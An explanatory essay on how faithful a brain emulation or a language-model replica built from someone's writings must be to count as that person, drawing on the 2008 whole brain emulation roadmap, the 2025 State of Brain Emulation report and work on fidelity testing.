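# How Faithful an Emulation or Data-Built Replica Must Be to Count as a Specific Person

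## What it means to copy a particular person

There are two main proposals for making a working copy of a particular human being. In the first, engineers scan the person's brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. In the second, they give a language model (an AI system that produces text) the person's letters, recordings or answers to questions, so that it replies as the person would. Only the second kind of copy exists so far. How closely a copy must match the person to count as that individual depends a good deal on what "counts" means, and writers on the subject use the word in several ways.

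The *original* is the living or dead person whom somebody sets out to copy, and a *copy* is any system meant to stand for that person, however it is made. One possible original is L. Stephen Coles, who studied ageing, especially in the very oldest people, and co-founded the Gerontology Research Group. He died in Arizona on 3 December 2014, aged 73, and according to Cryonics Archive's *Case Summary*, the cryonics organisation Alcor preserved his brain, without his body, the same day. Futurism's *Wake Up Buddy* recounts that the brain was kept at −146 °C for more than ten years before his friend, the cryobiologist Greg Fahy, began to biopsy it. Suppose Coles had also left forty years of letters. Someone could then try to make one copy from the brain tissue and another from the letters, and the two might share nothing except their original.

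### From the brain and from the letters

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that gave later work much of its vocabulary, divides the work on the brain into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating. Technicians usually preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, mostly with electron microscopes. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a *connectome*, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, give each connection a strength, attach the model to a simulated body and surroundings, and run it.

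A wiring map doesn't show how strongly or how fast each cell responds. With a living animal, researchers can record its neurons and adjust the model's equations until it fires as the recordings do. It is too late to do that for Coles. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that modellers without such recordings must infer the missing values from structure, which leaves many of them unconstrained. Electron microscopy is of limited help because it shows very little about the receptors and ion channels on which those values depend. So even a flawless map of Coles's wiring might fit many different models, and somebody would have to choose among them.

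A flawless map is itself a long way off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses (the junctions between neurons) was about one cubic millimetre, and people had fully proofread 104 of its neurons. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, in 2024, at 1/120th of natural speed. But they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, so the model had very little of his actual wiring.

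To build a replica from letters, someone collects and digitises them, fits a language model to them, and asks the model questions. Builders can fit the model in three ways, which they often combine. In *prompting*, the builder gives the model some of the material, with instructions, each time it answers. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for such systems, uses a prompt that begins "You are acting as a digital twin of a specific messaging app user" and includes an instruction to write a new reply in that user's tone and vocabulary. *Retrieval* adds a search step, in which software finds the passages in the archive that are relevant to the question and puts only those into the prompt, which helps when forty years of letters are too many to show at once. *Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on the person's text.

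In an early example, *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 language model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) applied prompting and retrieval to less polished material, ten years of one author's personal messages. They distinguish agents customised *for* a person, such as an assistant that has learned someone's preferences, from agents that replicate the person. Only agents that replicate the person are copies in the sense used here.

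This second route produces a *reconstructed replica*, a model of a person built from writings, recordings or answers, without a brain scan. Researchers also call this a "clone" or "digital twin"; here, "digital twin" means a replica that starts from survey answers.

### Emulation, simulation and fidelity

The two copies of Coles differ in what they reproduce as well as in what they are made from. A *simulation* reproduces outward results, but not necessarily the inner workings that cause them. An *emulation* also reproduces those workings, at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles.

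Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t and I its input. The state changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own states X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F = f as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Requiring F = f rules out a model that goes through quite different internal states and gives the right outputs only because G was chosen to produce them.

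Applied strictly, the definition would exclude brain emulations. A brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences in the starting state soon grow large, and no model could start from exactly the right state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model would then behave in a way the original brain might have. An emulation of Coles could meet this standard and still write a different letter on a given morning than he would have.

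Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and stated views very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They argue that this is because a diary contains far less information than it would take to single out the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of the missing information matters for a given purpose. For some purposes, such as answering a routine enquiry about an old paper, it may matter very little.

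The use of these terms varies somewhat. Schons writes in his essay that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's, yet the Allen Institute quotes him as saying that "in a sense" they are. Under the definitions above, the second usage is better, and a reconstructed replica is at best a simulation of what a person says.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a graded measure, separate from whether something is an emulation at all. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, use the word *fidelity* for how closely an emulation's characteristics correspond to the person's. Extended to data-built replicas as well, the term means the degree to which a copy's measured properties correspond to the original's. Fidelity measures resemblance rather than ability, so if the original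 was dyslexic, Linssen and Koene expect the emulation to be dyslexic too. They also note that a reconstruction that misses synapses could erase or distort memories. An emulation of Coles with that defect might have no memory of a conference he described in three letters, while the replica made from the letters might get every detail of it right.

### Four things "counts as that person" can mean

If both copies of Coles are running, the question of whether each counts as him could be about his role, mind, identity or authority. Sandberg and Bostrom include versions of the first three at the top of their scale of success levels but do not examine these further, calling them poorly understood and hard to put into operational terms.

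**Role.** The copy can do what the person did, and others accept it in that position. A copy of Coles would fill his role if it could, for example, check claims of extreme old age and answer his colleagues' letters to their satisfaction.

**Mind.** The copy has subjective experience of the same kind that the original's brain would have produced. Being the copy would feel similar to how being Coles felt.

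In the **identity** sense, the copy is Coles, or at least a continuation of him in which he survives. Sandberg and Bostrom's practical test is whether Coles, before the scan, could rationally have cared about the copy's future as his own.

**Authority.** The copy may speak for the person, so others should treat its consent, refusal or forgiveness as the person's own. The roadmap omits this sense, but it has already come up in court. Christopher Pelkey, an army veteran, died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing of the man who shot him, Pelkey's family played an AI-generated video in which his likeness, with an imitation of his voice, addressed the killer. His sister had written the script (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that the judge said the video felt genuine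 and that "his obvious forgiveness" fitted the character he had heard about that day.

There was no mind like Pelkey's behind that video, and the judge could compare it only with what others had told him about the man. Any standing it had came from the family and the court's permission. Whether it spoke for Pelkey at all is open to dispute. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the defendant argued on appeal that the court should not have allowed the video, and the state and the victims answered that it was clearly credited as the work of Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales. On their account, she was the one speaking, using her brother's face.

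In Coles's case, too, a copy could easily meet one of the four senses without meeting the others. The replica made from his letters might handle his correspondence well enough that nobody complains, and so fill part of his role, without experiencing anything. The emulation might have a mind very like his but be too slow to be useful in the role. At the speed of the Fudan model, it would take two hours to give an answer that took Coles one minute. If somebody started two emulations from the same scan, each could have a mind like his, but they could not both be numerically the same person as Coles, because they are two and he was one. This is one form of what Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, calls the "copy problem".

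A copy can also lack authority even if it meets every other condition. If Coles's will had named his daughter as executor (another invention), an emulation with his mind and memories would still have no authority to overrule her. Its makers might not want it to have that authority. Linssen and Koene think that needs, desires and goals could reasonably be expected to change when a person leaves a biological body, and an emulation whose goals had changed would be expressing its own wishes rather than the original person's.

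### Tests, and what they are tests of

A *structural test* checks the copy's inner parts and dynamics against the original's brain. Testers can compare the model's connectome with the tissue and its activity with recordings, checking how often particular neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes are distributed, and how closely cells fire together. For Coles, only the comparison with tissue is still possible. For the replica made from his letters, neither comparison is possible, because the numbers inside a language model do not correspond to his cells.

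A *behavioural test* compares what a copy says and does with what the original says and does, and it applies to both copies. Linssen and Koene list standard psychological tests of memory, planning and language, along with questions about specific memories. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a *personalised Turing test*, in which people who know the original try to tell the copy's responses from the original's. What such a test measures depends on its rules. In the game that Wellyanto and colleagues devised, a friend chats for up to ten minutes with the real person and an impersonator and then guesses which is which, but the players have to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers chose set topics partly to prevent questions like what one player gave the other for a birthday. An impersonator can therefore win by imitating the person's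 manner while knowing little of the shared past. Coles cannot take part in any such game, so his testers would have to keep some letters out of the replica's training and compare its replies with the ones he wrote.

Besides manner and memory, a person has *values*, meaning what they would choose or endorse across situations, including ones never yet observed. Coles's case shows why these are hard to infer from a record. He at one time rejected cryonics, apparently because he thought that cracking of the frozen tissue would make revival unlikely, but he eventually chose it. A replica trained only on letters from the years when he rejected it would also refuse, and its refusal would be consistent with the letters. Even his final choice is ambiguous. Futurism reports that he asked for his brain to be preserved and studied at a later date, so he may have hoped for revival, wanted to be useful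 to his colleagues, or both. Either motive would have led him to choose preservation in 2014, but the two would lead to opposite choices if somebody proposed using up the last of the tissue in an experiment.

On that day someone has to decide whose wishes to follow. The copy's answer is an instruction if the copy is Coles or is authorized to speak for him, but if it only resembles him, its answer is evidence of what he would have wanted, to be considered along with the memories of people who knew him. An AI system managing his estate would face the same choice as a human executor if it received a message from the copy, and a good likeness of his style would not settle it.

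Bioethicists already argue over a version of this problem. The personalised patient preference predictor (P4) is a proposed language model that would use a patient's own texts to estimate what treatment they would want if they could no longer say. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a family who believe that their mother's treatment no longer fits her values, and asks how much weight their view should have against a prediction generated from data. The P4's proposers would probably reply that they intend it as a voluntary aid. But where anyone can establish what the patient would have decided, courts give that priority over what others judge best for her, so a clinical team might feel bound by the prediction.

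## The success levels in the 2008 whole brain emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap includes a scale of success for brain emulation with nine entries, running from an inventory of the brain's parts to a copy in which the original person survives. The scale is mainly for tracking the progress of a research programme, so most of its entries concern brains in general, and only a few concern a particular person.

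| Success level | Criterion | Relevant properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of every object at a chosen size, with its properties and interactions | Low-level structure, chemistry and dynamics, accurate to the chosen resolution |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Resolution; enough information to get from structure to function |
| 2. Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with an entry for each low-level object in the brain | One-to-one match between scanned objects and objects in the model |
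| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness | Small-scale causal dynamics of the generically right kind |
| 4. Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species | Long-term dynamics and adaptation; appropriate behaviour; full capacity to learn |
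| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, and closer to the original's than to any other's | Correct internal and behavioural responses; most memories and skills kept; a familiar animal still recognisable |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation, or "person emulation" | Able to fill some social role, such as a job, and to win acceptance in it | Depends on the role; in the limiting case, passes a personalised Turing test |
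| 6b. Mind emulation | Subjective states of the same kind that the original brain would have produced | Conscious in the way a normal human being is |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Carries the original mind on: the copy is the same individual, or a successor in whom that individual survives | An object of rational self-concern for the person about to be copied |

### From a parts list to a working brain

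Levels 1a, 1b and 2 cover data assembled before any emulation runs. Level 1a is a parts list, which is general knowledge such as how each type of synapse behaves. Level 1b is a scan that records where everything is in one brain, and level 2 is a database that combines the two. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count any of these as a successful emulation, though they think each would be useful in itself.

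At level 3, the model must run and go through a good range of the basic states of a human brain, but it need not be able to hold a conversation. At level 4, it must be able to do what people in general can do, including learn. A level 4 emulation made from Coles's brain might talk, take up chess and grow fond of its visitors while remembering nothing of his life. It would not be any particular person, even though all its data came from him.

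Sandberg and Bostrom insist that an emulation's data come from one individual's brain from the start, although the model doesn't have to resemble that individual until level 5. One of their milestones is a model of a whole organism built from what physiologists know about its species, and they deny that this is a true emulation because it isn't based on any individual.

According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems says it has connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons and 50 million synapses to a simulated body, which then produced several behaviours. This looks like around level 3 on the roadmap's scale. It falls short of level 4, which requires the full range of behaviours as well as learning. To claim level 5, Eon would have to compare the model with the fly whose brain supplied the wiring, using behaviours that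 differ between flies.

Even success at level 3 is easy to overstate. In 2026, after researchers released a connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, people posted videos online of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reported that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find had no full loop from sensation to movement. The person who made a fly play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said that the model was overtrained on one piece of music and could not manage others. The model hardly used its visual input. A model can therefore contain an animal's real wiring even though most of its behaviour comes from training.

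### Three definitions of an individual copy

Individuality comes into the scale at levels 5, 6a and 6c, with a different definition each time.

The level 5 definition is comparative. Let s(A, B) measure how alike the activity of brains A and B is, where 1 means no measurable difference. A copy C of an original O meets the comparative clause if s(C, O) > s(C, B) for every other brain B. Suppose a woman's copy scores 0.60 against her, 0.50 against her sister, and lower against everyone else. The copy meets the clause by a margin of 0.10, but it is a poor copy. If the woman, measured again a month later, would score 0.95 against her earlier self, her copy scores 0.35 lower than that, and ordinary monthly variation can't explain the gap.

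Sandberg and Bostrom's wording also allows another reading, on which the copy must resemble the original more than any other brain *does*. This means comparing s(C, O) with s(B, O). If the two sisters scored 0.70 with each other, the copy would fail because the sister would match the original more closely, but if they scored 0.45, it would pass. This reading is arguably more useful, because a copy that matches the original less closely than a relative does has little merit. On both readings, though, the pass mark depends on who else exists, so someone with an identical twin would need a very good copy, while a rough one could be enough for someone unlike anyone else.

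The level's other conditions are loose, though not comparative. The copy must keep "most" of the original's memories and skills. If 0.60 were the share of memories that the woman's copy kept, it would have most of them but would have lost two in every five, possibly including those of her marriage. Its responses must also be "correct". The roadmap states no tolerance for this, but its separate suggestion that errors stay below the brain's own noise could supply one.

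The definition gives a research programme what it needs, a testable distinction between a copy of one brain and a generic brain. Sandberg and Bostrom propose starting with a snail or an insect. Researchers would train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation still showed the trained response. They would presumably also want to emulate an untrained animal, to make sure that the response came from the training and not from the model. A positive result would show that the emulation had preserved something individual, but not how much. Experiments on larger mammals would give more information about how well individuality, memory and skills survive.

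Level 6a does not generally require an emulation to copy a specific person. An emulation qualifies if it can do all the tasks of some normally human job and people accept it in that role, so a generic human emulation trained as an accountant could qualify without resembling any particular accountant. Resemblance to a specific person matters only in the limiting case, the personalised Turing test, where an emulation counts as like the original if people who know that person fail to detect a difference. A colleague who met Coles at conferences would probably notice different mistakes from a brother who grew up with him.

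Sandberg and Bostrom use "person emulation" in two senses. Early in the roadmap they define a mind emulation as one accurate enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and a person emulation as a mind emulation of a particular mind, so a person emulation must be conscious. In the table of success levels, the same label is another name for 6a, which does not require consciousness. An emulation of Coles that dealt with his correspondence convincingly but experienced nothing would be a person emulation according to the table but not according to the early definition. The early definition is closer to what most people would mean by a person, but the table's is easier to work with. When Muehlhauser interviewed the neuroscientist Randal Koene about the roadmap in 2014, he took whole brain emulation to mean 6a in order to set aside consciousness and personal identity.

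At level 6c, the copy has to be a continuation of the original, with a future the original could rationally care about as their own. Whether a copy meets this standard depends on what personal identity is, so neither a likeness score nor a panel of friends settles it.

The three definitions can therefore give different results for the same copy. The woman's copy, with its score of 0.60, might meet the comparative clause even if her friends could tell within minutes that it wasn't her. The replica made from Coles's letters has no scan or database, so it doesn't fit any of levels 1 to 5. If his colleagues could not tell its replies from his, it would pass the behavioural test in 6a. Its replies would not reveal that it wasn't an emulation, but it would still be ineligible because the criterion is for emulations.

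Sandberg and Bostrom do not examine levels 6a to 6c. They write only that it is not obvious how far the criteria for levels 4 and 5 might entail 6a to 6c. So they do not claim that a successful individual brain emulation would be conscious or would be the person emulated.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* takes a position only on the most detailed emulations. It argues that if modellers reached level 3 at a fine enough resolution, some or all of the other criteria would follow, assuming that mental properties *supervene* on physical ones, which means that two things alike in every physical respect must also be alike mentally. A simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough. An exact material duplicate would seem to meet every criterion, "possibly excepting" 6c, so even a perfect physical copy might not be the same person. The roadmap adds that this much detail is probably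 excessive, because brain function, psychology and mind seem to depend on larger structures than atoms.

### Scale separation

Any practical emulation has to leave out some detail, and it will work only if that detail doesn't matter. This is possible where there is *scale separation*. When processes in a system differ enough in size, energy or speed, usually by orders of magnitude, the large-scale ones can become independent of the details of the small-scale ones, so modellers can predict them without simulating the smallest parts.

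Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, where physicists can predict how the beam's modes grow and decay without following each atom. Similarly, a programmer can emulate a computer by keeping track of its bits and ignoring the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids have no such gap between scales, so predicting the large movements requires simulating the small ones too.

Researchers do not yet know which of these the brain is more like. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so a very small disturbance can sometimes grow into a difference in behaviour. This result is mainly evidence against models coarser than the single neuron. It does not settle whether modellers could safely simplify the chemistry inside each cell.

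The cut-off might lie at any of several scales. At the synapse, a simple rule for how signals and connection strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. At a finer scale, a model might track concentrations of a substance instead of its individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think a cut-off at minicolumns, small vertical groups of about a hundred cortical neurons, is less likely. They also regard the atomic scale as a likely cut-off, but one that would require a great deal of computation. In their view, whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no cut-off.

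The roadmap states the assumption in a stronger and a weaker form. In the main discussion, a parts list and a complete scan at the right resolution make it possible to meet the higher criteria. In the list of assumptions, a brain database at that resolution is sufficient for "one or more" of them, which could mean only levels 3 and 4. The difference matters for copying a person because a cut-off that preserves what all human brains have in common might lose what distinguished Coles's. For instance, if modellers replaced the chemistry of each synapse with a simple rule, the emulation might still be able to learn but lose some of what he had learned.

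To find the cut-off, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and then simplifying it until the effects become noticeable. The result depends on which effects the testers look for. If they check only that the simplified model still behaves like healthy tissue, they could miss the loss of all its individual characteristics.

### How much detail an individual needs

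The roadmap also lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled. The neuroscientist John Fiala introduced the scheme at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. The level numbers don't correspond to those of the success levels. The last column gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the processing power needed to run a human brain in real time, in floating-point operations per second.

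| Detail level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as modules, joined in a pattern common to the species | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time | 10¹⁵ |
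| 4. Spiking neural network | Adds firing properties, firing state and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins fit together | 10²⁷ |
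| 9. Distribution of complexes | Adds their locations and the internal geometry of cells | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus seemed to be that whole brain emulation would need detail level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9, although mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The roadmap acknowledges only thirteen workshop participants by name, so the poll reflects the opinions of a small group. The favoured range is also wide, since the estimated processing power rises ten-million-fold from level 4 to level 6.

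Fiala thought that a model would need at least detail level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and chance events at synapses contribute to the brain's computations. Other participants put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom report no argument for either figure, but level 2 would clearly be too coarse, because its connections follow a pattern common to the whole species and so can't represent anything peculiar to Coles. Level 3 could include some of his wiring, but it averages away the timing of individual spikes.

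Some individual traits may also depend on finer detail than level 4. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have associated a common variant of the gene with better working memory, apparently because it leaves more dopamine available. If scale separation holds, a coarser model might reproduce the effect with a few adjusted parameters. But someone would first have to find out which variant Coles carried and how it affected his neurons, which they could not learn from a wiring map.

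Linssen and Koene also doubt that a real system has one correct scale of description. Modellers often divide a neuron into thousands of short compartments, then merge some of them to save computing time. Errors grow gradually as more compartments are merged, and modellers have no well-established rule for when to stop. If whole brains are like this, it may be a mistake to look for the level at which a person's individuality appears. The builders would have to decide how much error to accept, and in which of the person's abilities and memories.

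### Koene's objection

Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, said in the interview with Muehlhauser that those involved more or less agreed that the resulting document was not a roadmap, because it did not lay out a concrete plan. His main complaint was that it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explicitly address *system identification*, which means inferring a system's inner rules from observation.

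To identify a piece of brain tissue in this way, researchers treat it as a black box. They choose the signals that matter, record what goes in and what comes out, and look for a function that predicts the output from the input. Koene's example is Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Berger used Volterra expansions, which have the general form

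y(t) = k₀ + Σₐ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σₐ Σ_b k₂(a, b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

where x is the input, y is the output, and a and b are delays. The weights in k₁ describe the effect of a single past input, and those in k₂ the extra effect of two inputs together. Researchers estimate the weights from recordings, and they can do so without knowing what every molecule in the tissue is doing.

This matters for the success levels because someone has to choose the signals. An engineer studying an electronic component would normally record the voltages that stand for 1s and 0s and ignore the heat. With a brain, choosing the signals means deciding what a satisfactory emulation must preserve, and Koene thought that questions about levels of detail could not be settled without that decision. He suspected that researchers would collect most of the data for an emulation at one level and more detailed data in some places.

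The charge of neglect is slightly overstated, because Sandberg and Bostrom name inferring function from scans as one of their main uncertainties and include demonstrating it among their milestones. But they hoped to infer function from images, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still described that problem as unsolved. Zanichelli and colleagues also identify a difficulty for Koene's approach. Passive recordings of a brain often fit more than one set of parameters, so researchers would also have to stimulate cells and see what changes.

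A later forum essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, divides the work along similar lines. Scanning reads out the state of a particular brain, much as one might read the weights of an artificial neural network, and "functionalization" is a largely independent problem. The COMT example suggests that some differences between individuals will have to be captured outside the scan.

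The division causes a further problem when the original has already died. Koene noted that without recordings of activity, modellers have to sample their parameters from libraries that relate structure to function. In Coles's case those libraries would have to come from other brains. Every value might be plausible for a human synapse of that shape, but the model would tend to make his unusual synapses ordinary. Enough such substitutions could turn an intended individual emulation into something closer to a generic one.

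### The 2025 criteria for a minimal emulation

The State of Brain Emulation report, by Zanichelli and colleagues, sets a different kind of threshold, a *minimal brain emulation*, which is the least that a model must have to count as an emulation instead of a simulation. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists five requirements. The model must include approximately all the neurons, be constrained by an accurate synapse-level connectome, and represent different types of cell. Each neuron must be at least a "point neuron", a unit that fires but has no shape, and the model must work at the timescale on which neurons fire.

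These five requirements correspond roughly to detail level 4 in the roadmap. A minimal emulation would therefore reach the lowest level that Fiala thought could capture an individual brain, but not the level 5 that other participants wanted. The requirements also leave out plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience, although the roadmap has a separate scale for it. A minimal emulation might therefore be unable to learn, in which case it would fall short of even the roadmap's generic human brain.

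The two versions define a *whole* brain differently. The report requires at least 90% of the neurons, and the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. In a human brain with 86 billion neurons, the 90% rule would allow 8.6 billion to be missing. The website's volume condition limits how many could be missing from one place, but neither version prioritizes neurons that matter for a particular person's memories.

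The criteria hardly address individual persons. In their preface, Zanichelli and colleagues exclude questions of consciousness and personality preservation. But their table of observable outputs includes "personality-defining characteristics", on a scale from no traits to a complete profile that emerges from the neural dynamics. This scale measures how much personality a model has, not whether that personality is the original person's, and none of the five requirements concerns personality.

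Only the requirement for an accurate connectome ties a model to an individual, since a connectome has to come from somebody's brain. An emulation built on a complete map of Coles's wiring would be tied to him in that way. Faithfulness concerns whether it also worked as his brain had. Zanichelli and colleagues measure this by how well a model's predictions match a "biological reference", but they do not require that reference to be the person whose brain supplied the map.

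## Structural tests: how closely the model must match the brain

Anyone who wants to check that an emulation works as its original's brain did must first decide how much mismatch to allow. The formal definition that Sandberg and Bostrom give, in which an emulation changes by the same rule as the original (F = f), also limits how far the model's state X(t) may stray from the original's state x(t):

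X(0) = x(0) + ε₂ and |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁

The model may start with an error of ε₂, but it must stay within ε₁ of the original from then on.

Chaos would prevent any brain emulation from satisfying this requirement for long. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which small errors grow roughly exponentially. If an error doubles every T seconds, it grows from its starting size ε₂ to the limit ε₁ in about T × log₂(ε₁/ε₂) seconds. Suppose that errors in an emulation of Coles doubled every tenth of a second, and that the scan was accurate enough for the initial error to be a thousandth of the limit. The emulation would cross the limit after about one second. A scan a thousand times more accurate would delay this by about one more second.

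It makes little sense to require a copy of Coles to pass this test, because his own brain would have failed it. If his brain could have started twice from almost the same state, with a few ions in different places, the two runs would have diverged just as quickly, and he would have been himself in both.

### Errors smaller than the brain's own noise

Rounding errors in a digital computer are unlikely to make a model fail the roadmap's softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's noise. Sandberg and Bostrom note that recordings of the electrical field around neurons commonly show background noise of tens of microvolts, which they take as a hint of how precise a simulation's variables need to be. A variable covering 100 millivolts in steps of 10 microvolts would need 10,000 values, and 14 bits provide 16,384. Wrong parameters and missing mechanisms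 are much more likely to make a model fail.

A tester could present the same stimulus to a living animal many times, measure how much its responses vary between trials, and check whether the model's responses fall within that range, but nobody can measure this variation for Coles.

Some critics doubt that a computer could imitate the noise. In *Misbehaving Machines*, the philosopher Corry Shores argues that noise helps neurons learn and that some of it follows a "wild" statistical pattern, in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. Shores concludes that a replica of a specific person would diverge from the original over time. A commentator who posted extracts from the paper replied that programmers can generate noise with that distribution as easily as any other, and can attach a physical source of randomness if they distrust the software. The reply seems right about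 the noise. The softer standard already allows for divergence as long as the copy might write the same range of letters as Coles, though it would not allow an error that shifted the whole range.

### Errors that all lean the same way

Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, each of weight 1, so that the correct total is 10,000. If the model's weights have independent random errors, typically of 1%, some weights are too high and others too low, and most of the error cancels. The typical error in the total is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, or 0.01%. If every weight is instead 1% too high, nothing cancels, and the total is 10,100, an error of 1%. This error is a hundred times larger, although the errors at each synapse are about the same size in both cases. In general, averaging N independent errors shrinks the typical error by a factor of √N, but averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the errors share.

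A 1% error can greatly change a neuron's net input because neurons receive inhibition as well as excitation. If the same neuron also had inhibitory inputs adding up to 9,800, its net input would be 200. Making only the excitatory synapses 1% too strong would raise the net input to 300, a 50% increase. Random errors of 1% in all the synapses would typically change the net input by less than 1%.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, applies this to a brain upload. He imagines a simulation in which every synapse releases slightly more serotonin than it should, where a harmless error would have been sometimes slightly more and sometimes slightly less. No single synapse would look wrong, since each would be within its ordinary variation. He worries that a small systematic skew of this kind could turn the person into a psychopath. (His essay is about how to specify a safe upload to an AI,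 but the difficulty exists whoever builds the model.)

Nobody knows how large a skew would have that effect, and psychopathy is a deliberately drastic example, but the general worry is reasonable. Common antidepressants act on serotonin signalling across the brain, and doctors prescribe them because such changes can alter mood. Sandberg and Bostrom write that neuromodulators affect things such as mood, consciousness, learning and perception, and think that an emulation would probably have to model all of their interactions. Researchers knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008, and the roadmap rated it very likely that an emulation would also need some not yet discovered. An emulation of Coles that left one out would have the same error throughout its simulated brain. It might remember every conference he attended but be colder or more reckless than he was.

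A tester can catch a bias like this by checking averages. If the measurement of a single synapse is uncertain by 20%, it can't reveal a bias of 1%. Averaging over 10,000 synapses reduces the uncertainty to 0.2%, which is small enough to detect the bias. This works only if the measurements don't share a bias, as they would if the instrument were miscalibrated. The tester also has to know which averages to check. Yudkowsky observes that a brain could equally well be described as computing whether the number of its synapse activations is odd or even, and nobody would care if an upload got that wrong. Someone has to decide which large-scale properties matter, even if every synapse is modeled accurately.

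### One rhythm, many circuits

The opposite mistake is to demand a match in details that make no difference. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) examined how much a real circuit can vary without changing its activity. They studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts from a small group of neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach. The neurons fire in a fixed order, and biologists already knew how they connect.

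They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions each of two of the neurons and six of the third, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits, and 4,047,375 of them (20%) fired in the right order. They then compared the rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if all 15 were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 circuits passed, about 2.2% of the total.

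The successful circuits had little else in common. Each of the 150 combinations of neurons could produce an acceptable rhythm with suitable synapses, and all but one of the synapses could take any strength in the range. The exception had to be weak, as it is in the animal. Prinz and colleagues then picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit from the successful ones and looked for others within 10% of each on every feature. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, and even within these groups most synapses covered the whole range of strengths.

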